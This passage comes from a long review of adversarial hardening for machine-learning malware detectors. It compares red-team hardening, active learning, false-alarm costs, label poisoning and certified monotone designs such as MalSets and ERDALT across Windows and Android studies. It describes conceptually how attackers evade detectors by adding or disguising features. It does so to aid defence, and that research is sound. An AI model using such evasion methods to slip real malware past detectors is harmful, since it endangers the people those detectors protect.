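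For each month from July to November 2024, the researchers retrained the model on that month's files and tested it on the next month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared in the month before.

One attack worked in feature space, shifting every pixel of the image by a small amount. The other, MalGuise, altered real programs while keeping them working. Li and colleagues compared nine versions of the detector: one undefended, six hardened against pixel shifts and two hardened against MalGuise.

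Hardening worked well against the attack used in training, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.2% for small pixel shifts and from 13% to 5.1% for MalGuise. A second version hardened against MalGuise lowered the MalGuise success rate to 3.2%, but it caught far less ordinary malware. The table shows how some versions did against larger pixel shifts and MalGuise, averaged over the five windows and three false-alarm limits.

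| Training | Success of larger pixel shifts | Success of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% |
| Small pixel shifts | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Larger pixel shifts | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against pixel shifts. Training on pixel shifts made no reliable difference to MalGuise's success rate, which varied more from month to month than between the models trained this way and the undefended model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pixel attack changing the whole image slightly, while altering a program changes only a few places in it.

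The two failures don't matter equally. A file in which nearly every byte has shifted a little almost certainly won't run, so a detector's vulnerability to pixel shifts may pose no practical danger. An owner who hardens a detector against pixel shifts alone is worse off, because the hardening protects only against files that no criminal can use. Gradient-based training of the commercial antivirus component failed in much the same way.

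Training a detector on small changes may not protect it against larger ones. A detector trained on small pixel shifts missed 3.2% of the files altered that way, but 75.9% when the shifts were four times as large. But in the raw-byte experiments by Lucas and colleagues, training on small changes also protected against larger ones. Testers therefore need to try larger changes than those used in training.

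Li and colleagues suggest that owners who expect both types of attack run two separately hardened detectors side by side and flag any file that either one flags. They haven't tested this, and the combination would produce the false alarms of both detectors.

In the study, the detector hardened against MalGuise kept its low evasion rate on malware from the month after its training data, including many new families. This is good evidence that hardening holds up between monthly retrainings, but not that it would last a year without retraining.

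### Testing against later malware

To measure concept drift, researchers train the detector on older samples and test it on newer ones. If they split the samples at random instead, the detector trains on some malware that is newer than files in the test, perhaps including close relatives of those files, and its results look too good. *TESSERACT* (2018), which introduced a widely used method for such tests, calls this temporal bias.

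It also warns of spatial bias, which arises when the test set contains an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half the test apps are malicious, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only a tenth of the apps are malicious, about 67% of its alarms are correct, although the detector hasn't changed. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, and split them at random. Their results can be used to compare attacks, but not to judge how any of the defences would cope with later malware.

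McFadden and colleagues tested detectors on apps in date order, with malware making up about a tenth of the apps. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year and 95.0% of the malware from 2024. The researchers did not alter any of these apps. In ordinary use, attackers may cause part of the decline, because malware developers often submit early versions to VirusTotal and rewrite them until no antivirus product flags them, according to research that *Trident* (2026) cites.

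### Keeping a detector up to date

*Trident* describes active learning as the main remedy for drift. At regular intervals, the owner picks some new samples, has experts label them, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. The owner can't have every sample labeled because, as Li and colleagues explain, labeling requires taking the program apart by hand or running it in a sandbox, and neither method can keep up with the number of new files.

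A common approach is to have experts label the samples the detector is least certain about. With a threshold of 0.87, a file that scores 0.86 would come before one that scores 0.02, since its label is likely to improve the model more. But experts may never see malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

Some owners may prefer to retrain only when they have evidence of drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests this approach with two drift-detection methods and compares it with retraining on a fixed schedule and never retraining. Attackers could also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) argues that a successful attack has to beat both the malware classifier and the drift detector, and finds that some attacks that work on the classifier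 work poorly on the drift detector. An attacker who learns about the drift detector may do better, as happened with the second model in PAD-SMA.

*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, reports that classifiers' results may remain inconsistent over time even with regular retraining.

### Three years of drift and a fixed attacker

McFadden and colleagues compared hardening with active learning on their seven Android detectors, using malware from 2022 to 2024. Active learning added 400 newly labelled apps each month. They also combined the methods in two ways. In the first, they hardened the detector at the start and then updated it each month with ordinary apps. In the second, which they call robust active learning, they also attacked each month's new malware and added the successful variants to the update.

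They measured ordinary detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 60% precision and 40% recall has an F1 of 48 out of 100. The table shows the F1 over the whole test period (roughly the monthly average) and REPLICANT's success rates with and without access to the model.

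| Method | F1 over time | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but did little to stop the attacks. Hardening stopped almost all of them, but it improved ordinary detection by only 2.8 points, with gains in four of the seven detectors and slight losses in the other three.

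The 0.1% leaves out malware that the detectors missed before any attack, and they performed poorly on unaltered apps, with an F1 of 29.5. So a criminal with new malware might not need to disguise it.

Updating a hardened detector with ordinary apps brought back much of its weakness, raising white-box evasion from 0.1% to 19.4%. The monthly updates contained no altered malware, so the detector may gradually have relearned to treat certain harmless features as signs that an app is safe. In the invented example, the settings screen's weight would drift back from −0.5 towards its old value of −1.5. Repeating the attack every month largely prevented the weakness from returning and kept the F1 score about as high as with active learning alone.

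**These attackers did not adapt.** Each learned its strategy once, in the detector's training period, and used it unchanged while the owner kept updating the detector. A real criminal would try something else once the old method stopped working. Against the detectors hardened over fifteen rounds, a newly trained attacker did far better than the fixed one. The 0.6% for robust active learning could also rise against a newly trained attacker, but nobody has measured by how much.

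The attackers also used the same set of changes throughout, so the experiment never combined new malware with new changes, as a real attacker might. The labels came from a finished dataset, whereas a detector's owner may have to wait weeks for the verdicts on new files to settle. Even with these easier conditions, the best F1 score over the period was about 50, compared with 80.4 for the original detectors in their first month.

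### How far the gain extends

Premise 4 is partly right about new strategies, as long as the red team's attack was strong and varied, but mostly wrong about new changes. The Android and Windows studies differ in almost every detail, yet in both, hardening gave little or no protection once the attacker made changes that weren't used in training. On later malware, the gain can last for years against an attacker who keeps using the same methods, but only if the owner repeats the hardening with each update.

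This weakens the case for a single round of red-teaming more than the case for a standing team that keeps collecting new changes and new malware. It also suggests that the final test would be better if the owner held back some types of change during retraining and gave them to the attacker afterwards, instead of using another batch of variants from the same tool. If the evasion rate then jumps, as it did from 8.7% to 91.3%, the low rate on familiar changes was a poor guide to what a criminal could do.

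## What hardening costs

To keep a detector hardened, its owner has to repeat the work with every update and pay for the computing and staff time. The hardened detector may also flag more harmless files or miss ordinary malware that it used to catch. Premise 5 of the argument for red-teaming is that the gain from hardening outweighs these drawbacks.

### Two more catches for 2,000 more alarms

Suppose a company's detector scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones a day, and that hardening raises its detection rate from 95% to 97% but also raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

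| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught per day | 95 | 97 |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 3.1% |

Each additional piece of malware caught comes with 1,000 more false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss one, the 2,000 extra false alarms each day take about 167 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people. A company without 21 spare analysts would probably start ignoring alarms, including some real ones.

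The exchange is worth making if:

harm prevented per catch × extra catches > cost per false alarm × extra false alarms

If each false alarm costs $5, the two extra detections would together have to prevent more than $10,000 of harm a day to justify the hardening. A hospital worried about ransomware might accept that trade-off, but a company whose detector mostly catches intrusive adverts probably wouldn't.

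Research tests can make the same change look harmless. Many report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a tenth of the test files are malware, the invented detector's F1 is 97.0 out of 100 before hardening and 97.1 after. With the company's real mix of files, F1 falls from 16 to 6. A good F1 score on a test set with plenty of malware is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in use.

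### Losses on seven Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues tested their seven detectors on apps, about a tenth of which were malware. The table shows each detector's F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month after training.

| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened against REPLICANT | Hardened against APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's linear model | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
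| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| **Mean** | **80.4** | **74.8** | **77.3** |

Detectors lost 5.6 points on average when hardened against REPLICANT, but three of the seven (Drebin's linear model, Sec-SVM and DRMD) account for more than nine-tenths of the loss. The other four lost less than a point on average. After hardening, REPLICANT got 8.8% of malware past the three on average, only slightly less than the 10.8% it got past the other four. The random forest lost 1.5 points and had the lowest evasion rate, 1.9%. An owner who can choose the type of detector may therefore be able to avoid most of this loss.

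Hardening against APG cost only 3.1 points, but it left most of the detectors open to REPLICANT, so the saving was a poor one.

Over three years without updates, hardening against REPLICANT raised the detectors' mean F1 slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5. Sec-SVM, which lost the most in the first month, gained 7.5 points over the longer period. These gains matter little to an owner, because a detector with an F1 below 30 needs replacing, hardened or not. With monthly updates, repeated hardening lowered F1 by less than a point, so the initial loss seems to shrink as the detector learns from newly labelled apps.

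None of these scores shows whether the hardened detectors raised more false alarms or missed more malware, which a company would want to know.

### Losses on a Windows detector

Li and colleagues set each version's threshold to flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files, so any loss from hardening appeared as missed malware. The table gives averages over those three false-alarm rates and five monthly tests. The ranges cover three ways of training on pixel shifts.

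| Training | Ordinary malware caught | Success of MalGuise | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 70.3% | 12.9% | 0.24 hours |
| Small pixel shifts | 66.6–69.0% | 11.6–15.0% | 0.71–1.08 hours |
| Larger pixel shifts | 57.5–60.1% | 10.2–14.8% | 0.71–1.08 hours |
| MalGuise, on the current month's malware | 70.0% | 5.1% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, on current and older malware | 31.3% | 3.2% | 18.40 hours |

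Training on altered versions of both current and older malware lowered the detection rate by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false-alarm limit. The average drop was 39 points, more than half the detector's previous rate. Training also took 76.8 times as long.

Training on both sets would be a bad trade-off even if every criminal used MalGuise. The undefended detector would then catch roughly 61% of the malware (70.3% × 0.871), and the version trained on the current month's variants would catch about 66%. The version trained on both sets would catch only about 30%, because it detects just 31.3% of malware even when the malware is unaltered. These are rough estimates, because the attack success rates come only from malware that all nine versions had caught.

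Training on larger pixel shifts was also a bad tradeoff, because it lowered detection by 10 to 13 points on average to protect against files that almost certainly wouldn't run.

The version trained on only the current month's variants offered a much better trade-off. It cut MalGuise's success by more than half and lowered detection by 0.3 points, which is much less than the variation from month to month. Li and colleagues tested no false-positive limit stricter than 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day at the invented company, so their results don't show how much detection the same hardening would lose at 0.1%.

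### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Bostani and colleagues studied what drives this trade-off by varying the data, features, detector type and training settings in one set of Android experiments. They conclude that the ratio of altered to unaltered samples controls the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In the mixed formula for adversarial training, λ sets this balance by weighting the loss on altered programs.

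The ratio probably explains much of the collapse in the Windows study. Li and colleagues replaced the older malware with altered versions instead of training on both, which amounts to setting λ to 1 for that malware. They explain that the detector then trained on older samples that resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new malware it would have to catch. Keeping the originals might have prevented part of the collapse, but they didn't test this.

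Too many altered samples may reduce robustness. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, a 2016 study, gave trained networks one more round of training with 20, 100 or 250 altered samples. Some networks became harder to fool at first, but further samples made them easier to fool again, with misclassification reaching 79%. However, one extra round is a weak test, and Bostani and colleagues find that more altered samples can make hardening considerably more effective. The right number seems to depend on the detector, so its owner has to try several.

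The detector's design also matters. In a linear model, changing a feature's weight to catch one variant affects every app with that feature. Bostani and colleagues suggest that updating such a model for new variants may also undo earlier repairs. This could explain the losses of Drebin's linear model and Sec-SVM, but not those of DRMD, a neural network that lost even more than Drebin's model.

Bostani and colleagues also find that hardening works better on short feature lists with most entries filled, as long as the detector and the training attack suit each other. Long lists with few entries filled leave more feature combinations that no training sample covers.

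Their results also qualify the case for training on working variants. Such variants help preserve accuracy on ordinary files, but the robustness they add depends on the data, features and detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found a large advantage on one antivirus component, but it may not appear elsewhere.

Bostani and colleagues advise judging a hardened detector by its improvement over the original, since some detectors already resist an attack fairly well. MalGuise got only 12.9% of malware past the undefended Windows detector, so hardening could stop at most about 13 more of every 100 files that the detector catches when they are unaltered. That gain was too small to justify losing 39 percentage points of ordinary detection.

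### Wrong labels in the training data

Hardening also adds variants to the training data that ordinary labelling methods are likely to mislabel. Košťál and Jureček measured the damage this can do in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They altered Windows malware with five attack programs and built two collections, one of 44,347 variants sorted by family and one of 33,596 sorted by type.

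They then trained classifiers of EMBER's design on ordinary files mixed with some of the variants. The variants made up 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share wrongly labelled harmless ranged from none to all. This gave 99 classifiers for each collection. The set-up simulates an owner who lets another detector label the variants, so any variant that fools that detector enters the training data labelled harmless.

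With no variants in the family-sorted training data, 26.1% of the test variants got past the classifier. When mislabelled variants made up 0.5% of the data, 92.8% got past. Correctly labelled variants brought evasion below 26.1%, apart from minor fluctuations. Adding variants still reduced evasion when a tenth of them were mislabelled, but increased it when a fifth were. In the data sorted by type, evasion started at 72.9%, and adding variants reduced it even with a fifth of them mislabelled.

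Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier's F1 on unaltered files was 0.9960 (out of 1) both before and after the 0.5% of mislabelled variants were added. An owner would have had to test it on altered malware to notice the problem.

The exact figures may not carry over to other detectors. The family-sorted data contained many similar files, and a classifier trained on them caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection, so it had learned little about malware in general. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the variants still worked, and they found after the experiment that one attack program had sometimes returned the same file for different inputs. Their evasion rate counts every variant the classifier misses, including any whose original it would also have missed. But the pattern appeared in both collections, and one would expect it after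 training a classifier to label disguised malware as harmless.

### Looking after the test malware

Labelling files by antivirus verdicts can lead to this mistake, because the variants that best evade detection would be labelled harmless. Testers know which malicious file each variant came from, so they can avoid it. They should record the original file and label the variant as malware only after checking that it still does harm. Labelling a broken variant as malware may train the detector to flag harmless code.

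Someone should also check a random sample of the labels. If 30 labels contain no errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. If 300 contain none, the rate is below about 1% with the same confidence. The larger sample is worth the trouble because 10% is close to the point at which the family-sorted data began to do harm.

The store of malware variants needs controlled access. Without it, someone could edit the labels to plant a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests won't find, or copy malware that has already evaded the detector. Testers should also be careful about sending variants to outside scanning services, because if a variant gets out and scanners label it harmless, another vendor may train on it with that label.

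### Computing and staff time

Computing time is often the smaller problem. The slowest version in the Windows study took 18.40 hours per monthly update, including 17.66 hours to alter older malware with 30 parallel workers. An owner can accept 18 hours of computing a month much more easily than a 39-point loss of detection. Hardening MalConv took Lucas and colleagues between one and ten days per run, which is harder to fit into frequent updates.

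Published figures for staff time are scarcer, but Košťál and Jureček describe what the work involves. The attack programs depended on outdated software, and some crashed or froze. The researchers fixed bugs, isolated each program, and wrote another program to split the malware into 2,000 to 4,000 batches and restart any that stalled. A vendor would have to keep such tools working for years. VirusTotal's daily limits spread the scanning over several days. The researchers couldn't give reliable running times because they shared their 64-core server with other users.

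Labelling new files also takes staff time. Li and colleagues settled on 500 labelled files per month because, with fewer, the detector became unusable at low false-alarm limits. Owners need these labels anyway to keep up with ordinary malware, so the cost of hardening should exclude labelling but include maintaining the attack tools and checking the variants.

### When the exchange is worth making

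In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2022) tried to put such costs on a single scale. They tested four commercial detectors, three of them based on machine learning, on 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files. Their model adds up the costs of labour, computing resources and damage from attacks, and accounts for how quickly each product detects an attack. The signature-based product ranked best under their starting assumptions. When they assumed that new and unusual malware does more damage than familiar malware, the machine-learning products saved more money.

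They didn't test hardening, but its value similarly depends on how common and damaging disguised malware is assumed to be. If it is rare and does little damage, even a small rise in false alarms can outweigh the benefit. A bank that expects skilled attackers has more reason to accept the extra false alarms.

The test also shows how hard it is to measure false alarms precisely enough to base a decision on. All four products were almost always right when they raised an alarm, though each caught only 34–55% of the malware. But a product that flagged none of the 982 harmless files could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. At the invented company, that range runs from no false alarms to 3,000 a day. An owner needs a far larger set of harmless files, preferably from the computers the detector will protect.

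The published evidence supports premise 5 for some ways of hardening but not for others. The random forest and the Windows detector trained on the current month's variants became more robust with little loss, while Sec-SVM and the Windows detector trained on both current and older variants lost far too much. To judge whether hardening is worthwhile, an owner can set an acceptable number of false alarms, then compare the original and hardened detectors at that limit on both ordinary and altered malware. Accuracy can be the deciding factor, as it was when Nasr and colleagues rejected adversarial training for Gmail's classifier.

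Hardening can also burden people other than the detector's owner. A vendor pays for the retraining, but its customers' analysts handle the extra alarms. The makers of harmless software may lose users when a detector blocks their programs, like the messaging app that the invented Android detector began to flag after hardening, and they have no say in where the vendor sets the threshold. A vendor that advertises a lower evasion rate should therefore publish the false positive rate before and after hardening, so that customers can work out how many extra alarms to expect.

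## Detectors designed to resist, compared with testing and repair

A vendor that hardens its detector has to repeat the work with every update, and it still can't tell whether a criminal will find a change to malware that its red team missed. Some researchers have instead tried to build detectors that certain changes can't fool, however often an attacker tries. Such a detector would not need red-teaming against those changes.

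### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a proof that no change of a stated kind can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. A test can only find changes that do this, and even if hundreds of variants fail, the result applies only to the attack the testers used. A proof rules out every evasion made with the stated changes, including those found by attack methods not yet invented.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a formal definition. Let M be the set of changes available to the attacker, and let P ≤ P′ mean that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ with changes from M, in any number and order. If φ(P) is the program's feature list, f the scoring formula and t the threshold, the detector is robust against M when, for every P and P′:

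if P ≤ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ t, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ t

The definition puts no limit on the size of the change. Guarantees for image classifiers usually cover only small changes, on the assumption that a person would notice a large one, but the victim of malware doesn't look at its bytes. The definition also ignores malware that the detector misses from the start. A detector that flags nothing is perfectly robust by this definition, so a guarantee is of little use unless the detector also has a good detection rate.

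### The monotone detector

The simplest guarantee comes from a monotone detector, which never lowers its score when a program gains a feature. For a linear detector like Drebin, the builder only has to forbid negative weights. If an attacker adds a set of features A to a program x, then:

new score = score(x) + sum of the weights in A ≥ score(x)

None of the weights is negative, so the sum can't be negative. The detector therefore still flags any malware that it flagged before the addition.

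In the invented example, the settings screen and the calendar view each had a weight of −1.5, and adding both hid the malware from the detector. The table shows the results of setting those weights to zero and leaving the threshold at 1.

| App | Score with negative weights | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Malware with settings screen and calendar view | 0.5 (missed) | 3.5 |
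| Harmless messaging app with text permission and settings screen | 0.5 | 2 (false alarm) |

The detector now catches the altered malware, but it also flags a harmless program because harmless features can no longer lower the score. The owner could stop this false alarm by raising the threshold to 2.5, but the detector would then miss any malware whose only suspicious feature is the text permission. It would also miss the original malware if its author concealed the call that reads the phone's identity number, because the score would fall from 3.5 to 2. The proof covers only the addition of features, so an attacker can still get past a monotone detector by removing, replacing or concealing suspicious ones.

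### Choosing features that attackers can't lower

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed this defence for Windows malware. They checked whether an attacker could easily switch each of an earlier detector's yes/no features on or off without endangering the malware. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories. They kept imported functions because an attacker can easily add one the malware doesn't need but can't easily remove one it uses.

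Incer and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on more than a million programs. The monotone classifier caught 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier with all the features. They call this drop the cost of security.

Detectors designed to resist evasion can also raise more false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotone detectors of malicious PDF files, with a false positive rate under 2%. An ordinary neural network had 99.9% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.07%. On a million harmless files, the network would raise 700 false alarms, and the monotone detectors could raise up to 20,000.

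A monotone formula gives no protection if an attacker can lower the features by adding content. For example, adding text full of some bytes lowers the share of all the others in EMBER's byte counts. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone neural network on EMBER's features, at least one of their attacks succeeded on 28.5% of the malicious files the network had caught, compared with 18% for an ordinary network. The constraint apparently removed useful information without adding protection.

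### MalSets and its guarantee against added content

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) try to reduce the drawbacks of securing Android malware detectors in *More Is Never Less*. Their detector, MalSets, uses multiple-instance learning, which treats a program as a bag of separate items and classifies the bag as malicious if at least one item is malicious.

A general-purpose text model turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 values called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature in the app produces. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, and because no weight is negative, it can't lower the score either. Suppose there are two channels, weighted 1 and 0.5, and the malware's highest values are 0.9 and 0.2, which gives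 a score of 1.0. If the attacker adds a calendar view with values of 0.1 and 0.3, the maxima become 0.9 and 0.3, and the score rises to 1.05.

Taking the maximum also helps reduce false alarms, because a sum can give a large harmless app a high score from hundreds of slightly suspicious features. Replacing the maximum with a sum kept the guarantee but lowered F1 by 2.1 points.

MalSets can also read features that first appeared after training. Detectors with a fixed feature list ignore these, and in this dataset 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A fixed list is a particular problem for a monotone detector. If a harmless app has every listed feature of a malicious app, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this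 problem affects 32% of malware when the list has 10,000 features and 3% when the detector reads every feature.

The detectors were trained on Google Play apps from 2021, updated each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested from July 2022 to December 2024. APG, the white-box attack, could add up to 100 code fragments to each malicious app. In a separate run, the attacker altered all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the monthly updates. Updating detectors with altered malware is a form of repair, so this run allows a comparison between repair and resistance by design.

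| Detector | F1, no attack | APG's success, no altered apps in updates | F1, all malware altered | APG's success, altered apps in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0% | 38.4 | 0.0% |
| Same design, negative weights allowed | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 7.5 | 79.6% |
| Drebin's linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
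| Drebin's linear model, no negative weights | 23.6 | 0.0% | 23.6 | 0.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0.0% | 23.9 | 0.0% |

The zeros followed from the proof, so the attacks mainly checked that the software matched it. The F1 scores are more informative. MalSets beats the older monotone detectors by more than 14 points, but scores almost 10 points lower than the same design without the constraint. The results tables give no false positive rates, so an owner can't tell how much of that loss would be false alarms and how much would be missed malware.

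Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers alter. The unconstrained version is clearly better when they alter none, while MalSets leads by only 1.7 points when they alter all of it, which is within the variation between training runs. Its lead grows to 8.1 points if the attacker keeps adding code until the detector classifies the app as benign with high confidence, so that the app is unlikely to go to an analyst for labelling. If F1 fell in proportion to the share of malware altered, a rough, untested assumption, the unconstrained version would stay ahead until attackers altered about 85% of malware, or a little over half with the more persistent attack.

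The comparison also puts repair at some disadvantage. The only altered apps the updated detectors learned from were those among the 400 labelled each month, and no owner attacked their own detector to produce more. Robust active learning, which includes such attacks every month, stopped almost all of a fixed attacker's attempts in the REPLICANT experiments.

Applying the constraint to only part of a detector can be worse than leaving it out. When Herzog and colleagues banned negative weights from just the last layer of DeepDrebin, a neural network, its F1 score fell from 37.5 to 17.5 and the APG attack still got all the malware past it.

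### ERDALT and changes learned from examples

MalSets offers no protection if an attacker replaces a suspicious feature with an equivalent one. ERDALT, a framework by Gimenez and colleagues, addresses some of these replacements. If an attacker swaps one system function for another that does the same job, the count of the old function falls by 1 and the count of the new one rises by 1. A monotone detector cannot safely rely on either count alone, but it can use their total, which stays the same.

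ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of altered malware. Its first layer, L, combines the original features by adding and subtracting multiples of them, and training pushes L towards combinations that none of the example changes can lower. A monotone network then computes the score from these combinations. If δ₁ to δₙ are the effects of n changes on the feature list, then:

L(features after) − L(features before) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

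Each term is zero or more, so no sequence of these changes can lower the score. The proof assumes that an attacker can produce only finitely many effects and that the training data includes all of them. This condition is hard to meet because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 altered files to learn from, and they describe ERDALT as empirically robust but not certifiably so.

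The tests used eight attack methods on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with up to a minute per attack. The ROC AUC figures (1 is perfect) are for unaltered files.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, EMBER features | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| ERDALT, EMBER features | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| Random forest after adversarial training | 0.976 | about 95% |
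| Random forest, only features that no example lowered | 0.952 | 100% |
| Monotone network, 40 hand-picked features | 0.690 | 100% |

ERDALT was more robust than the ordinary network and better at ordinary detection. However, it was no more robust than an adversarially trained random forest, which was better than ERDALT at ordinary detection. Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) reports that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training, but Gimenez and colleagues claim only similar robustness. They give no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so their results don't show how ERDALT would perform at the 0.1% limit that many owners need.

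The random forest scored 100% in attacks on 200 files, but by the 3/n rule its evasion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and it could be higher if criminals use changes unlike those in the examples. The monotone network's 100% is backed by a proof, which holds only if attackers can't lower any of the 40 features, but with an ROC AUC of 0.690 it would be a poor detector.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably reprocessed features. The robust detector's own verdict, for instance, can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The attacker's permitted changes can't lower a 1 to a 0, so a rule that flags every 1 is monotone. In principle, builders can therefore consider only monotone detectors without excluding any robust one. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find good features, which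 is most of the work of building a detector.

### Monotone models in a Microsoft product

Microsoft put its first monotone models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after the work by Incer and colleagues. These models detected less malware overall than ordinary models, so the company ran both kinds together. It later reported that one monotone model was blocking malware that nothing else had blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft gave no false positive rate, and outsiders can't check the 200,000 figure.

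One of Microsoft's examples is LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature. Criminals sometimes get the certificates needed for such signatures by impersonating a legitimate business. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures, so a signature can't make malware look safer. Incer and colleagues had kept signatures as a feature because they thought it would be hard to get a trusted organisation to sign malware. Their proof would still hold if a criminal obtained a certificate by fraud, but it wouldn't protect against that attack.

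### Why no detector can be perfect

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) showed that perfect defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems. A virus, in Cohen's sense, is a program that infects other programs. His argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* supposes that some procedure D can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself. If D's answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists. Leonard Adleman reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with a more abstract definition of a virus.

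The result rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that makes some errors. For example, a detector that flags every program misses no viruses, but it also flags every harmless program. The result doesn't conflict with the guarantee for monotone detectors, because that guarantee is about how two scores from a known formula compare and doesn't depend on determining what either program does.

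Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about idealised computers with unlimited memory, suggests a limit on what a detector's guarantee can cover. If a guarantee covered every change that preserves a program's behaviour, the detector would have to give the same verdict on any two programs that behave identically. Under the theorem, the only detectors that can always do this are one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. A useful detector's guarantee must therefore leave out some changes that preserve the malware's behaviour.

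### The case for design and the case for testing

Those who design detectors to resist attack argue that repair never ends. The hardened Android detectors resisted REPLICANT when it used familiar code fragments, but missed most of the malware once the attacker had new ones. A monotone detector would have withstood the new fragments too, because they only add features. Its owner wouldn't have to collect new fragments or repeat the hardening every month to keep this protection.

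Testers reply that a guarantee covers only the changes that someone thought to formalise, and the fraudulent certificates are an example. According to Help Net Security, the malware families TrickBot and PlugX hid the names of the system functions they used, so a detector that looks for those names in the file would have fewer suspicious features to find. Aditya Sood, a security engineer at the networking firm Aryaka, told the publication that he would treat ERDALT as one more layer of defence, not a foolproof solution.

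Attackers can evade a detector even with changes its proof covers if the proof doesn't match the detector. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) proposed banning negative weights from neural networks that detect malware, including a version of MalConv. They expected this version to resist appended content, but later studies evaded it by appending content, according to *Mal2GCN* (2021).

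Designing a detector to resist evasion is the better defense against added content, provided that the owner can accept weaker ordinary detection. That protection is valuable because adding content is the easiest way to change malware without breaking it. Testing and repair is the better approach to changes that the design's proof doesn't cover, and Rice's theorem implies that there will always be some. An owner can run a monotone model beside an ordinary one, as Microsoft did, to get some of the benefits of each.

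A guarantee also changes what the red team should look for. Trying thousands of combinations of added content against a properly built monotone detector would waste time, apart from a short check that the software matches the proof. The team would do better to look for working malware in which a supposedly fixed feature has disappeared. If it finds some, the owner can drop that feature or combine it with its substitutes, as Incer and colleagues did when they merged two ways of importing the same function.

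## Attacking one model and attacking the whole product

A detector is seldom used alone. Microsoft, for example, runs its monotone models beside ordinary ones, and either kind can block a file. Premise 6 of the argument for red-teaming is that improving the model also improves the product around it, and so the protection of the machines that use it. How much the product improves depends on what else examines the file, and in what order.

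### What surrounds the model

Vendors keep the design of their products secret, so outsiders must infer it from documentation and tests. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for Windows as three layers, from the least to the most resource-intensive.

| Layer | What it does | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
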